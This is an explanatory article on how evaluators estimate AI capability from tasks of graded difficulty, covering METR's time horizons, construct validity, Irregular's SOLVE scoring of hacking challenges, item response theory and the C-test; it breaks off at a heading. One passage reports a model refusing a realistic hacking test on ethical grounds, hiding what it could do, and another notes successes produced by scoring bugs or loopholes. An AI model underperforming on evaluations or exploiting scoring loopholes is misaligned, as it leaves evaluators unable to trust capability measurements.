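# Measuring an AI system's general intelligence with tasks of graded difficulty

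## What graded tasks are and what is inferred from them

Evaluators of artificial intelligence (AI) often estimate how capable a system is by giving it tasks that range from easy to hard and recording how difficult a task it can complete. The system is usually a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, together with software that lets it run commands and edit files. AI companies test their own models this way, as do outside groups such as METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California. People use the results to support claims ranging from "this model solves these problems" to "this model has human-level general intelligence". A result that is enough to establish the first claim may be weak evidence for the second.

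A task suite is a fixed set of tasks that evaluators give to every system they test. A task's difficulty is how much ability it requires, measured on a scale the evaluator chooses, such as the time a skilled person needs to finish it.

In a capture-the-flag challenge in computer security, for example, the solver has to find a hidden string of characters, the "flag", and producing it proves that the solver broke into or decoded the target. A long enough string is practically impossible to guess. METR's *Desiderata*, a list of properties the group wants in its test tasks, advises ending a digital forensics exercise with a random ten-character string rather than a yes-or-no question. Even with lower-case letters alone, there are about 141 trillion such strings.

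Suppose an evaluator has ten of these tasks, and skilled people need five minutes for the easiest and 20 hours for the hardest. A system solves the six easiest and fails the other four. If people need one hour for the sixth task and two hours for the seventh, the system's limit seems to lie between one and two hours. In practice, systems fail some easy tasks and solve some hard ones, so evaluators fit a statistical curve to the successes and failures. They use methods such as item response theory, which estimates solvers' ability and tasks' difficulty on one scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) expresses the result as a time horizon, which is the time people need for tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

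The method works only while the suite contains tasks that the system fails. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR's estimate of 12 hours for the model had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* that even its enlarged suite was close to saturation, the state in which the best systems solve nearly every task.

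Psychologists used graded tasks on children long before anyone used them on machines. In Paris in 1905, Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published 30 short tests, in rough order of difficulty, to identify schoolchildren who needed special help. Their 1908 revision assigned each item to roughly the age at which three quarters of children passed it. In the 1911 version, three-year-olds were expected to repeat two digits, four-year-olds three, eight-year-olds five and fifteen-year-olds seven. A child who did as well as a typical eight-year-old had a "mental age" of eight, whatever the child's real age. Binet believed that intelligence has many aspects, so he mixed tests of memory, comparison, comprehension and reasoning. AI systems have no comparable ages, so evaluators need another way to measure how hard an item is.

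### Performance, ability and proxies

Performance is what a system did on the tasks in front of it. Ability is the underlying property that, in the evaluator's view, explains the performance and would show itself again on other tasks. Nobody observes ability directly. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a score on a benchmark (a task suite with a scoring rule) is for this reason always an inference, and that most evaluators leave its premises unstated. The usual premise comes from classical test theory, a product of early twentieth-century psychology:

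observed score = true score + random error

The theory assumes that the errors average out to zero and are unrelated to ability. If so, the average score over repeated tests converges on the true score. Jo and Wilson argue that language models violate this assumption. A change in a question's wording, the layout or the model's settings can shift the score in a consistent direction, and repeating the question with the same wording does not remove the shift.

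Their experiment with seven open models on eight tasks also shows how the choice of premise changes the conclusion. One model was equally accurate at spotting sarcasm and at judging whether any word in a list belongs to a given category. The sarcasm questions were easier, so the model's estimated ability was lower on that task once the analysis accounted for difficulty.

A model can fail a task that it is able to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which means having a capability, from performance, which means displaying it successfully. METR gives the example of a model that refuses a realistic hacking task on ethical grounds, so the evaluator doesn't learn whether the model could have done it. It is therefore safer to treat the highest level that a system legitimately reaches as a lower bound on its ability than as its limit.

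A proxy is something measurable that stands in for what the evaluator wants to know. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, as an example. The quality of interest is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the score is the number of answers that exactly match the correct ones. The test's construct validity depends on how well this score reflects multi-step mathematical reasoning.

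Benchmark makers often don't show that their tasks measure what they are meant to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles from leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity. Most (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) adds that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities.

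Labelling a task with a capability does not show that the task measures it. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) describes an earlier suite whose makers labelled tasks with capabilities such as "exploration" and then pooled the scores of all tasks with the same label. The pooled score is only as good as the judgement behind the labels. Inferring capability from a captured flag relies on similar judgement at several steps. The flag is taken as evidence that the system broke one target, which is taken as evidence of skill at attacking computers, which may in turn be taken as evidence of general capability.

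### Why evaluators want such a measure

METR wants tasks that together give a "fairly continuous measure" of the "ability to do things in the world and achieve goals", and its motive is safety. It doubts that listing specific ways an AI system might cause a disaster, and testing for each, would be enough for an agent (a system that acts on its own over many steps) that can carry out multi-day expert projects in software, computer security, research and business. Such an agent might be dangerous in a way nobody had listed.

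METR wants its task suite to measure general capability over a wide range. If an agent solves most of the tasks, evaluators should be able to conclude that it is probably catastrophically dangerous. If it makes almost no progress on any of them, they should be able to conclude that such danger is very unlikely. METR presents these as aims, not as proof that the tasks correctly separate dangerous agents from others.

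METR also asks for a fairly even spread of difficulty. If half the tasks in a suite took people ten minutes and the other half took 20 hours, scores would soon rise as systems mastered the short tasks, stay flat for a long time even as their abilities improved, then jump once systems could do the long ones. Nobody could extrapolate from those scores. For a similar reason, METR wants the tasks to present agents with different obstacles. If every task required logging in to a website, a small improvement at logging in would raise the whole score.

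The tasks should also be new to the system. METR would rather ask a system to write an interpreter for a novel, obscure programming language than one for Python, since models have probably trained on Python's public source code. It would replace challenges from picoCTF, a security competition whose problems and solutions are widely available online, with unreleased challenges from another event. Ideally a task takes a human professional at least six hours, and some take more than 20. METR wants much of the difficulty to come from ordinary nuisances, such as messy data or a broken software installation, and less from a single clever trick.

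Some of METR's other preferences conflict with these. It prefers tasks that a computer can score automatically and that need no human participant, which makes a test cheap and repeatable but excludes much real work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that many of the tasks behind METR's time horizons are extremely unrealistic, and that the results reveal "almost nothing" about whether AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. This part of his criticism disputes the inference from the recorded successes to work in general, not the successes themselves.

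### Two senses of general intelligence

METR's phrase about doing things in the world doesn't include the word "intelligence". Writers who use the term "general intelligence" mean one of two things by it, and the same test result can be strong evidence of one and very weak evidence of the other.

General intelligence in the breadth sense is high performance across many kinds of task. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) takes this view of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard. It divides cognition into ten components based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological classification of human abilities, and makes each component worth 10% of the total score. The equal weights are meant to reward breadth. A system with perfect general knowledge and no other abilities would score 10%.

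In the efficiency sense, general intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new tasks. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, proposed in 2019 to measure a system's "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", as quoted in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). His definition accounts for what the system starts with, how much experience it has had, and how much the new tasks differ from that experience. If two systems start from the same point and reach the same skill, the one that needed less practice is more intelligent by this definition.

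GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, may be generally intelligent in one sense but not in another. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts that Bubeck and colleagues saw a form of general intelligence in the model's success at novel tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. On Chollet's view, a model with enough training data can gain skill without any general capacity to reason, so a list of successes, however varied, does not settle whether the model is generally intelligent.

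*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that performance definitions may be so loose that existing systems pass trivially, and that the efficiency definition may be tied so closely to one class of abstract puzzle that the test measures aptitude for those puzzles. *AI Must Embrace Specialization* objects to the word "general" itself, arguing that no system with finite resources could perform well at everything. Chollet concedes that human cognition is general only in a limited sense.

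### Four claims of rising strength

A result on graded tasks can serve as evidence for any of these claims:

1. The system solves these tasks.
2. It is better at this kind of task than its predecessor.
3. It is better across many kinds of task.
4. It has a certain level of general intelligence.

The successor to the system that solved six of ten security challenges might solve eight. Claim 1 would then be close to a plain record of events, but it would still assume that the successes were genuine. A faulty scoring program, an overlooked shortcut or a solution in the training data can each produce a success that is weak evidence of ability. In an early call for tasks, METR asked for tests in which success or failure is "a real indication of ability" and not the result of a bug or loophole.

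Claim 2 also assumes that the ten challenges fairly represent security challenges of that kind, that both systems were tested under the same conditions, and that the difference is not due to luck alone. Luck is a plausible explanation, because if both systems had a 70% chance of solving each challenge, the newer one would still come out ahead by two or more about 23% of the time. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

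Fair representation is harder to check. Bean and colleagues give the example of mathematics exams that forbid calculators, where examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on such an exam would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. METR had a similar problem when it revised its task suite in January 2026. Its estimate of the doubling time for the best time horizon since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, and METR (2026) thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It concluded that evaluators need to define the distribution of tasks they mean to measure.

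For claim 3, the evaluator has to assume that the kinds of task in the suite represent those outside it, and that a combined score does not hide large differences between kinds of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of its agents on internal research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. All of these tasks come from AI research at one company, so success rates could well vary more across unrelated occupations.

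Averages hide such unevenness. A system that scores 90 on five abilities and 10 on five others averages 50, as does a system that scores 50 on all ten. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a family of measures that vary how far a strength can make up for a weakness. The geometric mean, which lowers the score for imbalance, gives the uneven system 30 and the even one 50. Which figure is right depends on whether the evaluator thinks excellence in one area can compensate for near-incapacity in another, a judgment that cannot be derived from the test results.

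Claim 4 adds a definition of general intelligence and a rule for turning scores into levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes one such rule by Morris and colleagues, who compare a system's performance with that of humans and classify its range as either narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel found the two-way split too crude and proposed five levels of generality, the highest for a system that can perform the whole range of human cognitive tasks. The same system, with the same abilities, could be rated higher under one scheme than under another.

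Capturing eight flags is not enough to place the successor system on any of these scales. To measure intelligence in the breadth sense, the evaluator would need results for all the other abilities the definition names and a reason for the chosen threshold. Even these would not be enough to measure it in the efficiency sense without a record of the system's training. If one system solved the eight challenges after practising on thousands of similar ones and another did so after practising on a few dozen, their scores would be equal. On Chollet's definition, the one with less practice would be more intelligent, given the same starting point.

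## Deciding how hard each task is

To identify the hardest tasks a system can solve, and not just count how many it solved, an evaluator needs to know how difficult each task is. Evaluators estimate difficulty from expert judgement, the time people take, other models' failures, rubrics that rate what a task demands, or the complexity of the rule behind the answer. These methods can rank the same task differently, partly because some measure difficulty for people and others measure it for machines.

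### Points and expert judgement

The easiest method is to ask the person who wrote the task. People who write capture-the-flag challenges usually label them easy, medium or hard, or give each a fixed number of points. NYU CTF Bench, a set of challenges from a New York University competition, uses the points its challenge writers assigned, which run from 1 to 500. Such labels don't put challenges from several competitions on one scale, because one writer may give 300 points to a challenge that another would give 100.

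Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* describes a more structured way to judge. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for dangerous hacking skills, wanted to be able to state that a model reliably solves challenges of level 3, struggles at level 5 and cannot solve level 7. A judge who knows the intended solution rates four components from 0 to 10:

- how hard the code is to read and analyse
- how hard the flaw is to find
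- how hard it is to write a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw
- how much specialist knowledge the solver needs.

Each component combines narrower ratings, such as the length of the code or the number of different kinds of flaw. The overall score stays close to the highest component, so a challenge with simple code and a very difficult exploit still counts as hard. Irregular suggests that a newcomer to security research can solve challenges scored below 4, an experienced researcher those from 4 to 6.9, and an expert those from 7 to 8.9. Challenges scored 9 or above usually need top skills.

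A SOLVE score applies to a complete challenge, not to a flaw alone. Heartbleed, a well-known flaw in the OpenSSL encryption software, has no score of its own because the difficulty of exploiting it depends on what the attacker can see and is trying to achieve. Judges can't score a challenge that depends on a flaw they don't know about. The method's main drawback is the time it takes to study each challenge closely enough to score it.

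Irregular compared its SOLVE scores with results from DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian competition in which 1,424 teams solved at least one challenge. Across 16 challenges, the scores accounted for 83% of the variation (R²) in how many teams solved each one and 72% of the variation in how quickly the first team did so, with both measures on logarithmic scales. The two competition measures had an R² of 88% with each other, and Irregular doesn't expect any predictor to do better. These results are encouraging, but Irregular picked the 16 challenges itself, and it says the scores predict results about as well as the challenge authors' own difficulty labels. SOLVE's main promised advantage over such labels is that it works across competitions, which data from one competition can't test. Irregular also warns that different experts may score the same challenge differently.

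A capture-the-flag challenge usually tests a few skills, whereas a real intrusion can take many steps and last for weeks. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* extends the scheme to chained scenarios and adds four capabilities to finding and exploiting flaws: gathering intelligence, staying hidden, deceiving people, and planning the whole operation. Evaluators split the scenario into steps and use reference tables to rate each step on every capability except planning. For the breadth of a search, for instance, 0 means that the challenge supplies the exact target, 3 means a few related sources in one environment, and 10 means a hardened target that actively resists being studied. The capability scores *c* then combine into a step score:

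step score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + … + e^cₙ − (n − 1))

Here *n*, the number of capabilities, is five. The highest capability score affects the result most. A step that scores 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for staying hidden gets a combined score of 3.2, while a step with two scores of 3.0 gets 3.7. Evaluators use the same formula to combine the step scores into a scenario score, then add one fifth of the planning score.

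Irregular applied this method to a ten-step operation modelled on APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The two hardest steps scored 3.4 and 3.0, planning scored 4.2, and the total was 5.4. Those two steps alone would combine to 3.9, the other eight add about 0.7, and planning adds 0.8. By these scores, a newcomer could manage each step separately, but the whole operation needs an experienced researcher. That seems plausible, but it depends partly on dividing the planning score by five, which Irregular calls its current best estimate.

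### The time people take

Security competitions produce, as a by-product, data on how long people take to solve problems. Cybench, a widely used set of security challenges, grades each challenge by how long the first team took to solve it. Irregular points out several problems with this measure. Teams choose which challenges to attempt first, sleep at different hours, and sometimes wait while a computer works through a long calculation. Different competitions also attract teams of different skill, so their times are not directly comparable.

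METR hires people and times them as they attempt its tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 800 timed attempts totalling 2,529 hours. The participants were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Excluding the 66 tasks that take only seconds, this comes to about 30 hours of skilled labour per task attempted.

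METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's length. If three people finish in one, two and eight hours, their ordinary average is 3.7 hours and their geometric mean is 2.5. The geometric mean keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. In a January page on the method's limits, METR (2026) estimates that conventions like this could change a time horizon by a factor of more than 1.25.

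The more consequential convention is to discard failed attempts. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. David Rein of METR defends the choice in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025. He argues that a success proves someone can do the task in a certain time, whereas a failure may have little to do with difficulty. The person may never have used an essential tool or may have become bored, or the equipment may have broken. Because METR pays a bonus for success, people also have a reason to abandon a slow task for one they can finish.

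Discarding failures nevertheless makes hard tasks look shorter. Suppose two people finish a task in three and four hours, and two others give up after eight. METR's method gives the task a length of about three and a half hours, although half the people had not finished after eight. Medical researchers handle a similar problem with survival analysis, which would treat each abandoned attempt as evidence that the task takes longer than eight hours. Rein thinks METR would need more attempts per task to do this well. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that the data on human failures is worth using despite its flaws, because it shows how reliable people are on long tasks. If half of qualified people fail a task, a model that succeeds half the time is doing as well as they are.

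Who is timed matters even more. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to fix issues in METR's own code. Maintainers already know where the relevant code is and how its parts depend on one another, while skilled newcomers have to find this out first. The models' results on these issues were consistent with the contractors' times, but worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted.

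The people METR times are newcomers too. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its figures probably overestimate how long an expert would need, because people who do equivalent work in their jobs have much more context. The comparison with AI is fair in one respect, since the models receive the same instructions and lack the same context. But an employee who has that context would probably finish a task labeled ten hours in less time.

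METR hasn't measured how long humans take on most of its longest tasks. When it revised its suite in January 2026, it had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. In the previous suite it had measured 6 of 14, so adding long tasks reduced the measured share from 43% to 16%. The estimates come from experts or from the time someone took while checking the task. They can change considerably on review, and METR updated its time estimates for 26 tasks in the January revision.

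METR explains that timing people is very expensive. It also argues that random errors do little harm, because the longest tasks in the original suite were about 10,000 times as long as the shortest. Consistent errors are more serious. If tasks labelled 16 hours really take eight, a system credited with handling 16-hour tasks can handle only eight-hour ones. METR concedes that such errors could have led it to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

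Despite these problems, human time tracks difficulty for models. Kwa and colleagues found that models' average success rate fell as human time rose, with an R² of about 0.8, but that tasks that take humans equally long vary widely in difficulty for models. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) considers letting a task's difficulty for AI differ from its human time. METR is unsure of the effect but thinks the change is relatively unlikely to move the results outside their existing confidence intervals.

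Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, raised a different objection. People who can multiply 67 by 34 on paper need a couple of minutes, and people who can solve a simple differential equation need about as long, though there are far fewer of them. Rein accepts this and says that METR wants to leave expertise out. Other benchmarks already measure it, and models that solve olympiad mathematics have still failed at routine errands. He thinks the time competent people take may more closely reflect the number of actions a task requires. Human time is therefore a poor measure of how rare a skill is, which is often what people mean when they call a security challenge hard.

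### The failures of other models

Evaluators can also rate difficulty without involving people, by counting a task as hard if most models fail it. They can use item response theory to turn records of these failures into difficulty scores, which takes little extra work when the results already exist. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) collected results from a public leaderboard for six sets of questions in mathematics, science and reasoning. Between 4,354 and 5,870 models had attempted each set. The researchers scored every question by the pattern of failures, then sorted each set into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest. A newer family of models that was not used in the scoring also did worse on each harder group, so the ranking was not specific to the models that produced it.

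Most of the correlations between these scores and the usual human-based labels, including school grade, expert ratings, number of reasoning steps and question or answer length, were close to zero. The highest was 0.56, for answer length in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, but −0.08 in MATH. In MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, questions with longer answers tended to be slightly easier (−0.28).

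This is compatible with the result on human time, because none of these labels records how long people took, and several are crude stand-ins for difficulty. Kwa and colleagues' tasks also range from one second to 30 hours, and almost any sensible measure will separate such extremes. The range within a set of exam questions is much narrower, so other influences can easily hide a weak relationship. Together the two studies suggest that human-based grades reliably separate very easy tasks from very hard ones but don't reliably order tasks of similar difficulty.

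Kordi and colleagues also tested whether training at one level of difficulty helps at other levels. They trained each of seven small models (1 billion to 14 billion parameters) further on one of the ten groups and tested it on the other nine. Improvement was usually greatest in the neighbouring groups and faded with distance, but the pattern varied between sets. Models trained on the easiest MMLU-Pro questions did well on other easy ones, but their performance dropped quickly from the middle of the range upwards. In BBH, a set of varied reasoning problems, training on the hardest questions made models worse at easy ones than before. In GSM8K, training carried over moderately well for one family of models but hardly at all for the other.

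The researchers conclude that evaluators cannot assume a model that solves hard problems will also solve easy ones. The evidence is indirect, because the experiment gave models extra training on questions from a narrow band of difficulty, whereas a leading commercial model has trained on material of every difficulty. The finding is still a good reason to keep easy tasks in a suite even when the best systems are expected to pass them.

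Difficulty scores of this kind depend on which models were tested. A question that thousands of small models failed in 2024 may be trivial for later ones, and adding new models can change how the tasks rank. If every model fails two tasks, the results can't show which is harder. The method therefore gives the least information about the hardest tasks, which are especially important for evaluating the strongest systems.

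### Rubrics for what a task demands

The methods described so far give each task a single number, which doesn't show what makes the task hard. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates each task on 18 demands. Eleven are cognitive, such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding other people's minds. Five concern knowledge, from natural science to everyday life. The other two are "atypicality", meaning how unlikely the task is to have appeared elsewhere, and "volume", which grows with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs. Each demand has a rubric that runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above, with three example tasks for each level.

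In a classic psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and a child has to say where Sally will look for it. This task might rate 4 for understanding minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning. A task that requires ten correct simple additions rates higher for volume than a task that requires one, but no higher for quantitative reasoning. Rating tasks only by how long they take people would not separate these two kinds of difficulty.

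Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. Five people rated a sample and then agreed on a consensus, which had an average correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4o's ratings. Using a model makes it practical to rate thousands of questions, but its errors become part of the scale. The researchers accept that there is no true level against which to check ratings by either people or machines.

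They then tested 15 language models and estimated each one's ability on every scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time. To isolate one demand, they used only questions on which no other demand was rated higher. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science, based on about 3,800 questions that it answered with 62% accuracy. If the test makers had repeated the hardest of these questions 500 times, the model's accuracy would have fallen below 40%, but its estimated ability would have stayed at 4.3. Adding other models to the study would not change this estimate, because it uses only one model's results.

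Comparing a system's abilities with a task's demands can also explain why the system fails. If a system's levels on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the system will probably fail because its second ability is 2 and the task demands 4. Predictions based on the demand ratings were better than those of the rival methods the researchers tried, especially on new kinds of task. This supports the claim that the ratings reflect real difficulty for machines, even though the rating categories come largely from the study of people.

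The scales are coarse at the top, because level 5 includes all higher levels of difficulty until someone defines further levels. The first version also covers only text, and few of its questions involve much spatial or social reasoning. An evaluator of security agents would have to extend the scales to cover work with tools over many steps.

### The complexity of the rule behind the answer

José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers behind the General Scales, has also worked since the 1990s on a definition of difficulty that needs no record of success or failure. The original C-test, which he published with Neus Minaya-Collado in 1998, asked people to continue letter sequences produced by short computer programs. The definition he builds on is Levin complexity:

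Kt = the smallest value of (program length in bits + log₂ of the program's running time)

The sequence's difficulty is the smallest value among all programs that produce it. A program of 20 bits that runs for 1,024 steps has a value of 20 + log₂ 1,024 = 30 bits. A blind search that tries shorter programs first would need at most about 2³⁰ steps to find it. Each extra bit doubles this limit, so the scale measures how much the solver might have to search.

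The answer also has to be unambiguous. After *a, b, c, a*, every short rule gives *b* next. After *a, b, b, c, c*, the next letter could be *c*, if each letter appears one more time than the letter before it, or *d*, if every letter after *a* appears twice. The C-test excludes the second sequence because these two rules are about equally simple.

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, October 2026) presents a new version, C-test ONE, in which a small language model replaces the simple computer. A "program" is now a description in ordinary English, and it takes few bits if the model can easily predict its wording from the visible part of the sequence.

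1. A language model invents a rule, such as the first letter of each chemical element's symbol, which gives H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O and so on.
2. Another run of the model follows the rule several times to check that it gives consistent terms.
3. The model looks for rival rules. Repeating "H, H, L, B, B, C" forever also fits the first six terms, so the test shows more terms until no equally cheap rival is left.
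4. A small reference model receives the visible terms and a hint, such as "chemical elements", and has to produce the next terms. The cheapest hint that works gives the difficulty in bits, after adding the logarithm of the number of tokens (units of text) the model processed.

The system under test gets only the terms of a sequence and has to give the next five. The test maker starts from the rule and so knows the correct answer, even if nobody could have found it from the sequence. The reference model can be much weaker than the system under test because it only has to follow a hint.

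Of 151 generated sequences, 51 passed every check with Qwen3-14B, a small open model, as the reference. Twelve language models attempted them, and difficulty in bits correlated with success at −0.79. For the strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the fitted success rate fell below one third at about 190 bits, while the hardest sequence was rated at 380. The test could therefore grade stronger systems, although only a few sequences are rated above 190 bits.

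The evidence for the exact formula is weaker than the overall correlation suggests. Leaving out running time gave a correlation of −0.78, and measuring only how unpredictable the visible terms were gave −0.68. The scores are also upper bounds, because the search may have missed a description that would score lower, and they depend on the reference model. Using a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, certified only 32 sequences and tended to give them higher difficulty scores. Hernández-Orallo notes that the material is in English, draws mostly on Western culture and covers only sequences. Nobody has yet used the method to grade a hacking challenge, where the solver has to act on a system that responds.

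### One task under three methods

In an invented security challenge called "scattered flag", a small web shop has a well-known flaw that lets visitors send commands to its database. The flag is split into 200 pieces, each on its own page with a different layout, so no single script can collect them all. The table compares it with three other challenges, using invented figures.

| Challenge | Expert's score (0–10) | Time for a skilled newcomer | Earlier models that failed |
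|---|---|---|---|
| Guessable password | 1 | 10 minutes | 10% |
| Scattered flag | 2.5 | 5 hours | 60% |
| Weak cipher | 5 | 1 hour | 35% |
| Memory bug | 7 | 3 hours | 80% |

Scattered flag is the second easiest of the four tasks by expert judgement, but the hardest by human time and the second hardest by model failures. The expert sees a simple flaw and a simple exploit, but people find the work slow. Models fail because small errors accumulate. A model that copies each piece correctly 99.5% of the time gets all 200 right in only 37% of attempts. On the General Scales, the task would rate high for volume and low for reasoning.

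Suppose a new system solves every challenge except the memory bug. An evaluator who ranks challenges by human time could report that it solved the hardest one, a five-hour task. An evaluator who ranks them by expert judgement would report that it reached level 5 and failed the hardest one. The system captured the same three flags in both reports, so the choice of ranking affects only claims that go beyond these tasks.

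### Matching the method to the purpose

Difficulty for people is the right scale for measuring what a system adds to human effort. Irregular treats a SOLVE+ score as an estimate of "uplift", the gap between what a user could do alone and what the user can do with a model that solves the challenge. Even if an expert-level step is easy for a model, a novice with access to that model gains an expert's capability. Structured judgement works well for this purpose in security, particularly for new challenges that evaluators want to keep secret and so can't release in a competition. Human time is better for claims about how much work a system could take over, provided that evaluators report whose time they used and whether they measured or estimated it.

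Predicting where a system will fail requires knowing how hard tasks are for machines. Failure rates are an easy way to rank current models on an existing suite, but they can't grade a new task until models have tried it. Rubrics can grade a new task in advance and indicate which of a system's abilities is likely to fall short. Algorithmic complexity can grade tasks beyond every existing system because it doesn't depend on anyone having solved them, but it currently works only for puzzles with a hidden rule.

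## Turning successes and failures into an ability estimate

An evaluator who knows how hard each task is can estimate a system's ability by fitting a curve that relates the chance of success to the gap between the system's ability and the task's difficulty. Evaluators use this method because the simplest summary, the percentage of tasks solved, ignores difficulty and depends as much on the mix of tasks as on the system. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI gives each AI model, both use this kind of curve.

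### Why the percentage correct misleads

METR's original suite mixed software tasks of 30 seconds or less with tasks of a minute to 30 hours. Kwa and colleagues report that the first version of GPT-4 solved 98% of the short tasks and 23% of the main group of longer ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released two years later, solved 100% and 58%. In a suite with nine short tasks for every longer one, the two models would score 90.5% and 95.8%. With the proportions reversed, they would score 30.5% and 62.2%. The newer model's lead would grow from 5 points to 32 solely because the mix of tasks changed.

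The mix of easy and hard tasks in a suite can reverse a ranking. Suppose system A solves 95% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, while system B solves 85% and 40%. A leads by 80% to 76% if four-fifths of the tasks are easy, but B leads by 62.5% to 57.5% if half are easy and half are hard.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, write a benchmark score as an average over difficulties:

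score = (s(d₁) + s(d₂) + … + s(dₙ)) / n

Here d₁ to dₙ are the difficulties of the *n* questions, and s(d) is the system's chance of solving a question of difficulty d. The function s is a property of the system, but the test makers choose the difficulties.

The researchers estimated the difficulty of every question in 25 popular benchmarks and rescaled each benchmark's difficulties to run from 0 to 1. They then calculated how far, on average, each benchmark's questions would have to move along this scale to be evenly spread. The distance was at least 0.10 for ten benchmarks and reached 0.178 for ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. An even spread is a neutral default, but an evaluator who cares mainly about attacks that take experts several days should want mostly hard tasks.

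The distance also limits how much a benchmark can distort the average gap between two systems. Suppose the gap never changes faster than 50 points per full range of difficulty. A distance of 0.16 can then distort the average by at most 8 points (50 × 0.16). A 10-point lead on an evenly spread test could shrink to 2 points on the benchmark but could not become a deficit.

Benchmarks can also lack questions at some difficulties. The 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which developers often use to monitor training, has 30 questions, and its five largest gaps cover half of its difficulty range. Progress inside one of these gaps would not show in the score, however often the test was repeated. Sun and colleagues found a gap of at least a tenth of the range in eight of the 25 benchmarks. Small benchmarks are especially prone to such gaps, but HumanEval, with 164 programming problems,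 has one that covers 16.5% of its range. Because each scale covers only the benchmark's own range, a single unusually hard question can create such a gap.

### The one-parameter model

Item response theory replaces the percentage with an estimate that accounts for difficulty. Its simplest formula follows from the assumption that a solver's odds of success equal the solver's strength divided by the task's hardness. A solver of strength 6 facing a task of hardness 2 has odds of 3 to 1, or a 75% chance. Taking natural logarithms turns the ratio into a difference:

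log(P / (1 − P)) = ability − difficulty

P is the chance of success, ability is the logarithm of strength, and difficulty is the logarithm of hardness. Solving for P gives the one-parameter model, also known as the Rasch model:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. It is 73% when ability is one unit higher than difficulty, 88% at two units and 95% at three. When ability is one, two or three units lower, the chance is 27%, 12% or 5%.

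Suppose five security challenges have difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and a system solves three of them. The evaluator looks for the ability that makes this result most probable. With this formula, that is the ability at which the expected number of successes is also three. An ability of 0 gives 2.5 expected successes and an ability of 1 gives 3.3, so the estimate falls between them, at about 0.59.

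If every challenge were one unit harder, the same system would solve 2.15 of the five on average, or 43% instead of 60%. An evaluator who accounted for the added difficulty would still estimate its ability at about 0.59.

This simple formula uses only the number of successes, so a system that solves the three hardest challenges and fails the two easiest gets the same 0.59 as one that solves the three easiest. The first pattern might mean that the hard challenges contain a shortcut, or that the system's skills are very uneven. Evaluators need to look at the individual results to find out.

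When nobody knows the task difficulties in advance, evaluators can estimate them together with the abilities from a table of which systems solved which tasks. Sun and colleagues did this for most of their benchmarks, using 12 AI models of widely varying strength. A task's failure rate alone is not enough to estimate its difficulty, because a task that only weak systems have failed may be easier than one that strong systems have failed. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, since adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty does not change the predictions.

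### Adding a slope

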